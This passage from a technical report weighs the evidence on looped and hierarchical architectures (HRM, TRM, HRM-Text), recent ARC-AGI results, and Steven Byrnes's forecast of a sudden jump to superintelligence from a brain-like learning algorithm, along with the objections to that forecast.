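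## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a fast module and a slow one that take turns updating each other, whereas the looped transformers in the previous section repeat a single block. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented it as a brain-inspired design in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Most of them work at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore.

HRM has only 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 puzzle tasks. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 according to the paper (41% in later accounts), ahead of much larger language models such as OpenAI's o3-mini-high, at 34.5%. If the brain-like design caused this result, that would be good evidence that a better architecture can let AI learn from far less data.

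ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two attempts are allowed.

### How the loops work

Each module is a four-layer Transformer with its own state, which it keeps from one update to the next. The loops are nested:

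1. The fast module updates its state twice, using its own old state, the slow module's state and the puzzle.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using its own old state and the fast module's result.
3. Steps 1 and 2 run again, and the network then reads a proposed answer from the slow module's state.
4. The outer loop starts another round from the states that the last round left behind, so the network can correct its answer.

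With F for a fast update and S for a slow one, this gives:

```
round 1    F F S  F F S  -> answer
round 2    F F S  F F S  -> answer
...
round 16   F F S  F F S  -> answer
```

A round has six updates of four layers each, or 24 layers, so 16 rounds amount to 384 layers.

During training, the computer compares the model's answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights before the next. Backpropagation covers only the last fast update and the last slow update of the round, and treats everything earlier as fixed. This uses much less memory than backpropagation through time. Wang and colleagues also consider it more plausible for a brain.

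The halting rule determines when the network moves on to another puzzle. After each round, the network estimates the value of continuing and the value of stopping, which is the chance that its current answer is entirely correct. If the value is 0.8 for continuing and 0.6 for stopping, it runs another round. If the values are then 0.85 for continuing and 0.9 for stopping, it stops. Training sometimes forces a few extra rounds at random, so that the network also learns what happens when it continues. In tests, HRM runs all 16 rounds regardless of the rule, so the rule saves time only in training.

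### The claimed link with cortex

Wang and colleagues point out that higher areas of cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones do. They also cite two brain rhythms, slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100). The slow module is supposed to plan while the fast one works out the details. But Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that the modules do not correspond to particular rhythms.

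The paper's most specific comparison with the brain uses the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a network's activity effectively spreads over. After HRM was trained on Sudoku, this measure was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex is about 2.25. The difference between HRM's modules came from training, since an untrained HRM showed almost none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. It doesn't show that the difference helps HRM solve puzzles, or that it arises for the same reason as in a mouse.

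### What produced the score

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, did its own test of HRM and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize considered this impressive for such a small model, and thought the drop from 41% was too small to suggest serious overfitting to the public tasks. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025.

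The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop, accuracy stayed within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. They hadn't tuned the Transformer's settings, and HRM used more computation, so the gap may overstate the benefit of two speeds.

The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement during training raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled accuracy.

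This helps to explain why an ordinary Transformer of the same size scored only 21% in the original paper. Wang and colleagues had added the two-speed design and the outer loop together, and most of the improvement apparently came from the outer loop.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached the same conclusion about the hierarchy in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The network did as well as the original or slightly better, and the run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

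Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that the two modules don't have fixed roles either. In Sudoku, the slow module's state held the developing solution, but in mazes, the fast module's state held most of the developing path. The maze result doesn't fit the idea that the slow module plans and the fast one handles details.

#### The case for repeated refinement

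These tests refute the claim that the two-speed hierarchy is the main cause of HRM's score. They support a more general claim about recurrence, because the outer loop is a form of recurrence over depth.

Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku results show this. HRM and two simpler looped transformers corrected more squares from step to step, and one of the simpler networks solved slightly more puzzles than HRM did. An ordinary Transformer and a GRU each left more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. The GRU, a relative of the LSTM, is recurrent over a sequence but doesn't revisit its answer. The networks had roughly equal numbers of weights, but the looped ones did much more computation per puzzle.

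Wang and colleagues tested whether more layers could make up for this, as they partly did in vision. On a set of 3.8 million Sudokus, deeper Transformers were more accurate, but their accuracy levelled off far below HRM's, which was nearly perfect. This is evidence that the loop does something a plain stack of layers doesn't easily learn, though HRM also received a correction after every round.

That correction may be a large part of the benefit. ARC Prize trained a network with up to 16 rounds and then tested it with only one. It scored more than 15 points higher than a network both trained and tested with one round. On ARC-AGI-1, the loop therefore seems to help mostly by improving what the network learns. In monkeys, by contrast, extra processing of a difficult picture improves the response to that picture.

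#### How much HRM learned from few examples

HRM trained on the examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks it was later tested on. The answers to the test grids stayed hidden, so this wasn't cheating. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the evaluation tasks' own examples, HRM still scored 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from learning the specific tasks in the test, rather than from general skills learned from other puzzles.

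HRM also doesn't see a task's examples when it produces an answer. It receives the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, and it must have learned during training which rule goes with that code. To solve a new task, it needs further training on that task's examples, whereas a person can look at two or three examples and apply the rule straight away.

The figure of 1,000 tasks also excludes augmentation. The developers made up to 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring the grids. HRM solved many variants of each test puzzle, reversed the changes in its answers, and submitted the two most common ones. ARC Prize found that 300 variants worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best performance. Training on the variants mattered more than using many of them to choose the final answers.

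Augmentation gives the network knowledge it would otherwise have to learn, for example that a rule usually still holds when the colours change. It is an inductive bias that comes from the training data instead of the architecture.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the refinement but dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network. It stores a current answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. The network updates the notes six times and then the answer once, and it runs this sequence three times in each round. Like HRM, it can run for up to 16 rounds.

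| Test | Ordinary Transformer, 27 million weights | HRM, 27 million | TRM, 5 to 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Difficult Sudokus | 0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Difficult mazes | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |

(The Sudoku result is for a version of TRM without attention, which did badly on the other tests.)

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed individual parts of TRM and measured the effect on Sudoku:

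| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for the notes and the answer | 82.4% |
| Four layers with fewer repeats | 79.5% |
| Two layers with fewer repeats | 73.7% |
| Backpropagation through only the last two updates, as in HRM | 56.5% |

Wang and colleagues had given biological reasons for both the separate networks and the shortened backpropagation, but here both made the network worse. The shortened backpropagation, which is supposedly closer to how a brain learns, made it worse by 31 points.

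Repetition did help up to a point, but accuracy fell to 84.2% with the equivalent of 72 layers per round instead of 42. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that repeating a tiny network works better than using a larger one because the larger one overfits, but she has no theory to support this. Her suspicion fits the finding by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues that loops help most when training text is scarce, since the Sudoku networks trained on variants of only 1,000 puzzles.

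However, a loop over depth may not be necessary for the ARC-AGI scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small Transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. It was trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU, while TRM's training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s. The Transformer does feed its output back in, as a language model does, because it produces the answer one token at a time.

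### Applying the design to language

Sapient's next system was a language model with 1 billion weights, described in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team trained it in 46 hours on 16 H100s for about $1,472, using 40 billion different tokens, some of them more than once. They report that it is competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion weights that used 96 to 432 times as much computation.

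HRM-Text runs three fast updates and one slow update, then repeats the sequence. It has no halting rule, and it doesn't use the rounds of refinement that raised HRM's score on ARC-AGI-1.

Most language models start with a broad collection of web pages and books, but HRM-Text trained only on instructions and answers. These included exercises, worked mathematics problems, and FLAN, a large collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. Other AI models had written many of the answers, and the $1,472 doesn't include the cost of those models. The training text also resembled the tests much more than ordinary web text does.

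Wang and colleagues made two other changes. They trained the model to predict only the answers, not the instructions, and they let every word in an instruction draw on later words as well as earlier ones. They then tested each change with the same amount of computation:

| Design | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Predict everything | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer | Predict answers only | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
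| Transformer | Answers only, two-way attention | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM | Predict everything | 43.7 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| HRM | Predict answers only | 50.6 | 79.9 | 54.2 |
| HRM | Answers only, two-way attention | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

(GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems.)

For the ordinary Transformer, the two changes to training added between 13 and 27 points. Then switching to HRM added another 8 to 9. HRM's benefit also depended on the training method. On MMLU, HRM scored 3 points higher than the Transformer with the first method and nearly 8 points higher with the last.

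Every row of the table uses the same instruction data, so the table doesn't measure how much those data contributed. A comparison with Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, suggests they contributed a great deal. The ordinary Transformer in the third row, which has no loops, scored 75.1 on GSM8K, almost the same as Olmo 3's 75.5, and beat Olmo 3 on MATH by 48.4 to 40.0. Olmo 3 was clearly better on MMLU, at 65.8. The Transformer used about 250 times less computation than Olmo 3, so most of the headline saving of up to 432 times doesn't come from the architecture.

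Some test questions also appeared in the training data. On DROP, a reading test, nearly a third of the questions overlapped heavily with the training text. HRM-Text scored 85.5 on those and 81.1 on the questions with no overlap. The difference is small, and Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the other tests. But they checked by matching strings of words, so they would have missed reworded questions.

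The best evidence for the architecture is a comparison with 3-billion-weight Transformers trained on the same amount of text with about the same computation. The better of them scored 56.7 on MMLU, 4 points below HRM-Text. Simpler looped designs didn't consistently beat these larger Transformers, which agrees with the scaling studies of looping. HRM may therefore be better than most looped designs, but the result comes from its developers, and they haven't tested it above 1 billion weights.

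They also compared HRM with TRM on language. At 0.6 billion weights, the two performed similarly, but TRM needed twice the computation, and at 1 billion its training became unstable. Separate modules helped with language, although a single network had been better at Sudoku. Because language requires learning so much more, the extra weights may have been more useful than the protection against overfitting.

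### Where ARC-AGI scores stand

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly since HRM appeared. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks, and that four teams passed 85%. The winning score a year earlier was 24%. HRM's 2% came from a different hidden set of tasks, but the gap is far too large for the difference in tasks to explain.

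Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes one of the top systems of 2026, which also uses such a loop. A language model with 176 billion weights writes programs to solve each puzzle, tests them and revises its answers. The loop is in the software around the model. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design choices rather than any single one.

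Small models have improved as well. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, puts AI agents in interactive games without telling them the rules or the goal. Under the standard test conditions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with software that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

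## The forecast of a sudden jump from a brain-like design

Most of the loops that researchers have added to AI models have saved a modest amount of computation or none. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects a far larger gain from a brain-like design. He thinks the cortex runs a learning algorithm that nobody understands yet, and that AI will surpass human abilities very soon after someone gets that algorithm working. His forecast is a much more detailed version of the idea that AI has the wrong design, though loops play little part in it.

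### The argument

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes a case that comes down to six steps:

1. Human intelligence comes mostly from one learning algorithm, which the whole cortex runs.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome.
3. It is a different kind of algorithm from the ones behind today's language models, and a more powerful one.
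4. Someone will eventually find it.
5. It will need very little computing power.
6. Once it does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence will take two years at most, and perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

Superintelligence here means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field.

For the first two steps, Byrnes points out that the cortex looks much the same throughout, with about 100 million repeating units of around six layers each. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, and evolution can't have prepared it for those. So at least one algorithm exists that can do all this. He also notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, none of which has led to a simulation with practical uses.

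The third step has less support. Neuroscientists may fail to recognise a familiar algorithm when cells carry it out. Networks trained by backpropagation also predict the responses of IT neurons fairly well, which is mild evidence that the cortex isn't learning something completely different from what they learn, though different algorithms can arrive at similar results. If the brain does have a special ingredient, it could lie outside the cortex, for example in the deeper structures that handle reward.

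*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes, 2021) assumes an algorithm fundamentally unlike deep neural networks, and not only in its wiring, such as one that infers probabilistic programs. Byrnes adopted this assumption for the sake of argument and said he didn't exactly believe it. A looped transformer or a recurrent CNN trained by backpropagation would not qualify, so their small gains are only weak evidence against his forecast. The loops in cortex are also only weak evidence for it, since they are a feature of wiring.

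The sixth step depends on how the algorithm would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, unable to go far beyond what people already know. He compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, but little more to get it well past that level. Most of the research on a brain-like AI would therefore happen while it still looked unimpressive. Once it reached human level, its developers could also run it faster, enlarge it and copy it.

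### How much computation it would take

The 2021 essay starts from an estimate in a report on AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who called it the lifetime anchor. It is the amount of computation a human brain does while growing up:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The first number is roughly the median estimate from Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power, and the second is about 30 years. Cotra put the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at around $10 million in 2019. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used 10²³ FLOP over 14 days, so using 10²⁴ FLOP on the same hardware would take 140 days.

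Cotra multiplied the figure by about 1,000, because she expected computers to learn less efficiently than brains, and she gave the whole approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast. One of her reasons for the low weight was that several companies could already afford such a training run, and none had produced an AI that transformed the world.

Byrnes replies that people can't run an algorithm they don't know. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into operations on a chip. He expects a factor below 1, because a computer can carry out the brain's algorithm without imitating its cells. For example, if 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around a ring to produce a rhythm, a simulation has to update all 30 neurons and their connections repeatedly, but a programmer who knows what the ring is for can compute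 the rhythm with sin(ωt + φ).

By 2025, his estimate was much lower. *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that a single gaming GPU could train a human-level AI from scratch, with 1,000 times less computation than language models used in 2022. If a large model then took around 10²⁴ FLOP, his estimate comes to about 10²¹ FLOP, a million times lower than Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁷. No measurement can narrow this range until someone has the algorithm.

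Byrnes also guessed that turning rough research code for a new kind of algorithm into an industrial system would take three to six years. Deep learning took seven years to go from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion weights, in 2019. He expected the new algorithm to take less time because it could use much of the money, hardware and expertise from those years. Including time for training, he put the probability that the whole process would take less than ten years at above 25%. The two years in the later forecast start only once the algorithm is already producing results that look relevant to human-level AI.

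### Whether AI needs to copy the brain

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence about how hard it is to build powerful AI, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. Birds are far more intricate than the first aeroplanes, but to fly, engineers needed an engine with enough power for its weight, not an understanding of feathers.

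The reasoning is easiest to see with probabilities. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that a simple, large network would be enough for human-level AI and that it wouldn't. If evolution would produce a complicated brain 95% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second, then finding that the brain is complicated moves you from 50% to 51% in favour of the second. (The numbers are made up, but the conclusion holds whenever the two percentages are close.)

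Kokotajlo was arguing against people who think AI must be far away because the brain is so sophisticated. His point also weakens the claim that AI has to adopt the brain's design to get much further, but not the claim that the brain's design would be more efficient. Planes can fly without flapping their wings, yet a more birdlike plane might still burn less fuel. Byrnes could accept nearly all of Kokotajlo's argument and still expect a large gain in efficiency from the brain's algorithm.

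### Whether someone would have found it already

Companies and universities have searched for better learning algorithms for decades, and the rewards for finding one are enormous. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear suddenly, long after they became possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. A proof can be hard to find even if it is short and elegant.

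Several recurrent language models have roughly matched Transformers, which suggests that designs close to the Transformer don't offer an easy hundredfold gain. These results are much weaker evidence against such a gain from a kind of algorithm that few people have tried.

A more serious objection is that the jump may not be sudden. Researchers would presumably get an incomplete version of the algorithm working before the complete one, and they could combine it with language models, so there might be years of useful but imperfect systems. Language models also have a fairly simple core, and turning it into today's products took a great many people years of work.

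Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the new AI do impressive work but kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. He adds that neuroscientists have already written some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would quickly fill in the gaps once people understood the outline. But failing to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there won't be one, especially when nobody knows how the algorithm works.

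#### What the history of language models suggests

Byrnes later looked for support in the record of large language models (LLMs). In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction to model size. He allows about 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for changes they didn't test, which multiply to about 9×.

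Byrnes argues that a small number supports the forecast of a breakthrough, though it might seem to count against it. If researchers get close to a method's limit soon after discovering it, then a new method should also reach its limit quickly, and the change will look sudden.

He says this is not very strong evidence, and that he has no experience training language models. The estimate also excludes much of what made them useful, such as better training data, longer contexts, and training to reason and to follow instructions. He lists all of these as important, but puts them in other categories. The Transformer was a large improvement in 2017, but producing ChatGPT took five more years and many of these additions. A brain-like algorithm could also need its own additions.

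Byrnes replies that his algorithm wouldn't depend on human data and would need so little computation that researchers could test ideas very quickly. But the short timetable in step 6 depends on the low estimate of computation in step 5, which is one of his least certain. If each full training run needed a data centre for months, the same research could take many years.

Powerful AI could require a new approach and still arrive soon. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point by listing and dating the discoveries that led to current language models: modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. On that list, recent major ideas came only a few years apart. In 2025, Byrnes himself guessed that human-level AI would probably take another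 5 to 25 years.

### Whether the brain is close to physical limits

A brain that runs on 20 watts and does 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. That is about 7 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at body temperature, 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This weakens another objection, that evolution has already pushed the brain close to what physics allows and so AI's disadvantage lies mainly in its chips.

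That difference overstates the room for improvement, because an operation in the brain involves more than one bit, has to be reliable, and has to send its result through tissue to other cells. People who place the brain near the limit think these requirements explain most of the difference. Others think a good deal of waste remains.

This dispute matters less to the forecast of a sudden jump than it seems to. The physical limit applies to the energy used per operation, but Byrnes expects the gain to come from how much a system learns from a given number of operations, which the limit does not determine. The brain could be near the limit on energy per operation and still run an algorithm far worse than the best one possible.

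### From an efficient brain to a better architecture

The argument at the start of this report took the brain's low power use as a sign that AI may have the wrong architecture. Byrnes's own figures show why this inference fails. He assumed that a chip does about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule, so matching the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. The chip and the brain do the same computation in this comparison, so the whole factor of 10,000 comes from the hardware.

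Byrnes later marked the chip figure as doubtful, and the gap is much smaller for current AI chips. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. Real programs rarely reach that speed, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Whichever figure is right, comparing watts mostly measures hardware.

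It helps to split up the energy that a brain or a machine needs to learn something:

energy = joules per operation × operations per example × number of examples

Hardware determines the first factor. Architecture can affect the other two, but so can several other things that differ between brains and AI. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep a network's wiring fixed and change one of the others:

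| Possible cause | Experiment with the same wiring |
|---|---|
| Low-power hardware | Run the trained network on a different kind of chip and measure the energy |
| Learning rule | Train on the same data with a different rule |
| Evolution | Replace the random starting weights with a starting point more like a newborn's brain |
| Complex neurons | Use more neuron-like units, with the same total number of operations |
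| Richer data | Train on what a child or a young animal sees and hears |

If one of these changes brings a network much closer to the brain's efficiency, the wiring was not the main problem. The case for architecture would be strong if none of them helped but a change of wiring did. The causes may also interact. *Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) describes a rule relating the density of ion channels, the pores that neurons use to produce electrical signals, to the size of the cell. The rule holds in nine of ten mammalian species, the exception being humans, whose neurons have fewer channels than it predicts. Wack proposes that this saves energy for long-range connections. If that is right, the wiring of the human brain depends partly on how much energy its cells use, and an engineer with different hardware might want different wiring.

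#### The learning rule

Backpropagation works well on a computer but is hard to carry out with neurons. Suppose a network's output is too low by 0.5, and one unit feeds into the output through a connection of weight 2. Backpropagation multiplies 0.5 by 2 and assigns that unit an error of 1, which determines how much its incoming weights change. For a neuron to do the same, the strength of its synapse onto the next neuron would have to affect its own incoming synapses. Signals cross a synapse in only one direction, so there is no obvious way for that information to travel back.

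Backpropagation has other difficulties as a model of how the brain learns. It alternates between a forward and a backward pass, and it has to store every unit's activity in between. It sends precise positive and negative numbers, while neurons send spikes. The silencing experiments also suggest that feedback in cortex changes the activity of the neurons it reaches, whereas the errors in backpropagation change only the weights.

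In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward signal doesn't have to be exact. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through separate connections with fixed random weights. If the backward weight in the example is 0.5 instead of 2, the unit receives an error of 0.25, which is the wrong size but still pushes the unit in the right direction. A backward weight with the wrong sign would push it the wrong way at first, but during training the forward weights gradually come to roughly match the backward ones.

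Feedback alignment does well on small tasks but much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Methods that also train the backward weights come closer to backpropagation's performance. Other proposals use the difference between predicted and actual activity as the error, or have each neuron receive feedback and forward input on separate branches.

Most of this work tries to explain how a brain could get results similar to backpropagation, so it provides little evidence that the brain's rule is better. The Tiny Recursive Model did much worse at Sudoku when trained with HRM's shortened backpropagation, which is supposedly closer to the brain's rule. However, nobody knows what rule the cortex uses. If the cortex's rule allows it to learn much more from each example than backpropagation does, Byrnes could be right about a large gain even if the wiring of today's networks is fine.

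The learning rule might also explain some of the wiring. Wack proposes that feedback in the brain carries signals like those of backpropagation, and that rodents, primates, humans and whales each have a different architecture for producing them. The proposal is speculative, but if many of the cortex's loops exist to carry error signals for learning, a CNN trained by backpropagation already has a substitute for them, and adding loops would not supply anything it lacks.

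#### What evolution built in

A language model starts from random weights, while a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Comparing how many examples each needs leaves out what evolution has already supplied.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. The cortex has around 10¹⁴ synapses, so storing even one bit for each would take over 12,000 gigabytes. The genome therefore can't contain a list of connections, and Byrnes concludes that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to describe briefly.

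But 750 megabytes is not very small for a program. HRM would fit into it about 14 times at two bytes per weight. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but that part could still hold rules for how brain areas connect, what an infant pays attention to, and what it finds rewarding. These rules could greatly reduce how much the brain has to learn without being a better general algorithm.

Evolution could easily help a baby to see, move and deal with other people, but it can't have supplied knowledge of algebra or rocket design, which is why Byrnes puts so much weight on recent inventions. However, each generation learned from the ones before, so the speed at which humanity developed science doesn't measure how efficiently one brain learns alone.

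#### The data

The usual evidence that AI learns inefficiently is that a large language model trains on trillions of words, while a child may hear around 100 million by adolescence. But the data also differ in kind, because the child gets years of continuous sight, sound and touch, can choose what to look at, and has people who explain things in context.

Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood ran a more direct comparison in 2023. They raised newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object appeared on a screen. They built virtual copies of the chambers, recorded images from the viewpoint of an animal moving through them, and trained vision transformers on those images without labels. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles.

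So when the data were similar, a network with neither convolution nor recurrence did not need noticeably more data than a young animal. The task was simple, and the result doesn't show that the same would be true of language or reasoning. But this is the kind of test in the table, and it shows that at least part of the apparent gap comes from comparing learners with different experiences.

Better data can also make up for a lot of computation in language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of language tests. Training it cost $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. He suggests this reduction could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of the hardware, and 8× from better text. He chose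 the numbers to fit the total, so they are only an illustration, but data would be the largest factor.

Byrnes doesn't think a lack of data will hold back a brain-like AI. In the 2021 essay, he expects videos, books and virtual environments to be enough, with a little practice in the real world at the end.

#### Complex neurons

A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs and applies a simple nonlinearity. A real neuron has thousands of synapses spread over its branches, and inputs on the same branch can strengthen each other. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests that the diversity of the brain's cells could show how to improve AI.

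In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a single neuron is. They started with a detailed computer model of a large neuron from rat cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore came from that receptor, which lets inputs on the same branch amplify each other.

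If every neuron computes as much as a small deep network, the brain has far more computing power than its number of neurons suggests. Its abilities would then be less surprising, since the brain would be doing more computation without necessarily having a cleverer design. This higher estimate of its computing power might also raise the lifetime anchor. Byrnes could answer with his example of the ring of neurons, because a complicated cell may compute something that a simple program could. The experiment shows how hard it is to imitate everything the neuron does, and some of that may be irrelevant to thinking.

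An AI company would gain from more complex units only if those units did more with the same number of operations. If a neuron-like unit needs as many operations as the small network it replaces, it is mainly another way of arranging the same computation.

### What AI in late 2026 adds to the dispute

*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever further training they get and whatever software surrounds them. Byrnes's example of something they couldn't do is writing a business plan, founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

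Language models have since done things that such a barrier seemed to rule out. The Riemann hypothesis, his example of a problem no one had been able to solve, was proved in November 2026 with the use of AI. It had been open for 167 years, so it still supports his point that a solution can stay hidden for a long time. But the proof makes it much harder to defend the idea that language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge.

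ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, comes closer to testing what Byrnes means by intelligence, which is working out things one doesn't already know. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The near-perfect scores of OpenAI's models depend on software that carries their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model can gain a great deal from its earlier reasoning with no change to its layers. But the games are short, and learning the rules of one is much easier than building a new science.

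Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, have both said that artificial general intelligence has arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test.

These systems were not built on cortical wiring, so they support Kokotajlo's argument that AI can advance far without copying the brain. They are weaker evidence about how much compute AI needs. The largest models have used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP for training, so an algorithm that needs much less compute could still exist, and the brain remains the best reason to think so.

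Byrnes still holds the main claim. On 4 December 2026, he repeated in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) that the secret of human intelligence is a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. He now emphasises that people keep changing the connections in their brains as they learn, while a language model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use.

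Byrnes has proposed a thought experiment that would test this. Researchers would train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject to read while it works. He predicts that the model could not understand them well enough to make progress, because each new idea depends on several others and the model reads its own notes with unchanged weights. His critics reply that a model could learn to write explanations that are easy for it to use later. If the model learned the subject, that would remove one of his main reasons for expecting language models to fall short. If it failed, that would show that language models need a better way to learn after training, which might or might not resemble the cortex.

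Stronger language models also make a sudden jump less likely to happen in the way Byrnes describes. He expected them to help with the search for a new algorithm in the way that search engines and programming tools do, but an AI that can help settle the Riemann hypothesis is more capable than those tools. If such systems find the algorithm, the discovery will be part of a longer period in which AI improves AI, and the world will already have very capable machines. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and said he wasn't sure it mattered to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

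## What a better architecture is worth in computing and in time

Byrnes expects a learning algorithm that needs 1,000 times less computation than the language models of 2022. On fresh text, a looped transformer that runs more passes later in training has saved about 26% of the computation. These savings are easier to compare when converted into time. AI companies train with more computation every year, so a better architecture lets them reach results sooner that they could otherwise have reached by waiting.

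### From a multiplier to months

Suppose a new design needs m times less computation than the old one for the same performance, and training budgets grow g-fold each year. After t years, a company using the old design has gᵗ times as much computation. It catches up with what the new design can do today when gᵗ = m, so

t = ln(m) / ln(g)

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, an estimate for notable AI models. At that rate, a design twice as efficient is worth ln 2/ln 4.1 = 0.69/1.41 years, or about six months. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models.

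| Change | Compared with | Compute multiplier | Time at 4.1× a year | Time at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running some layers twice, lowest estimate (6.8% saving) | Same kind of model without the loop | 1.07 | 0.6 months | 0.5 months |
| Running some layers twice, highest estimate (18.0% saving) | Same kind of model without the loop | 1.22 | 1.7 months | 1.5 months |
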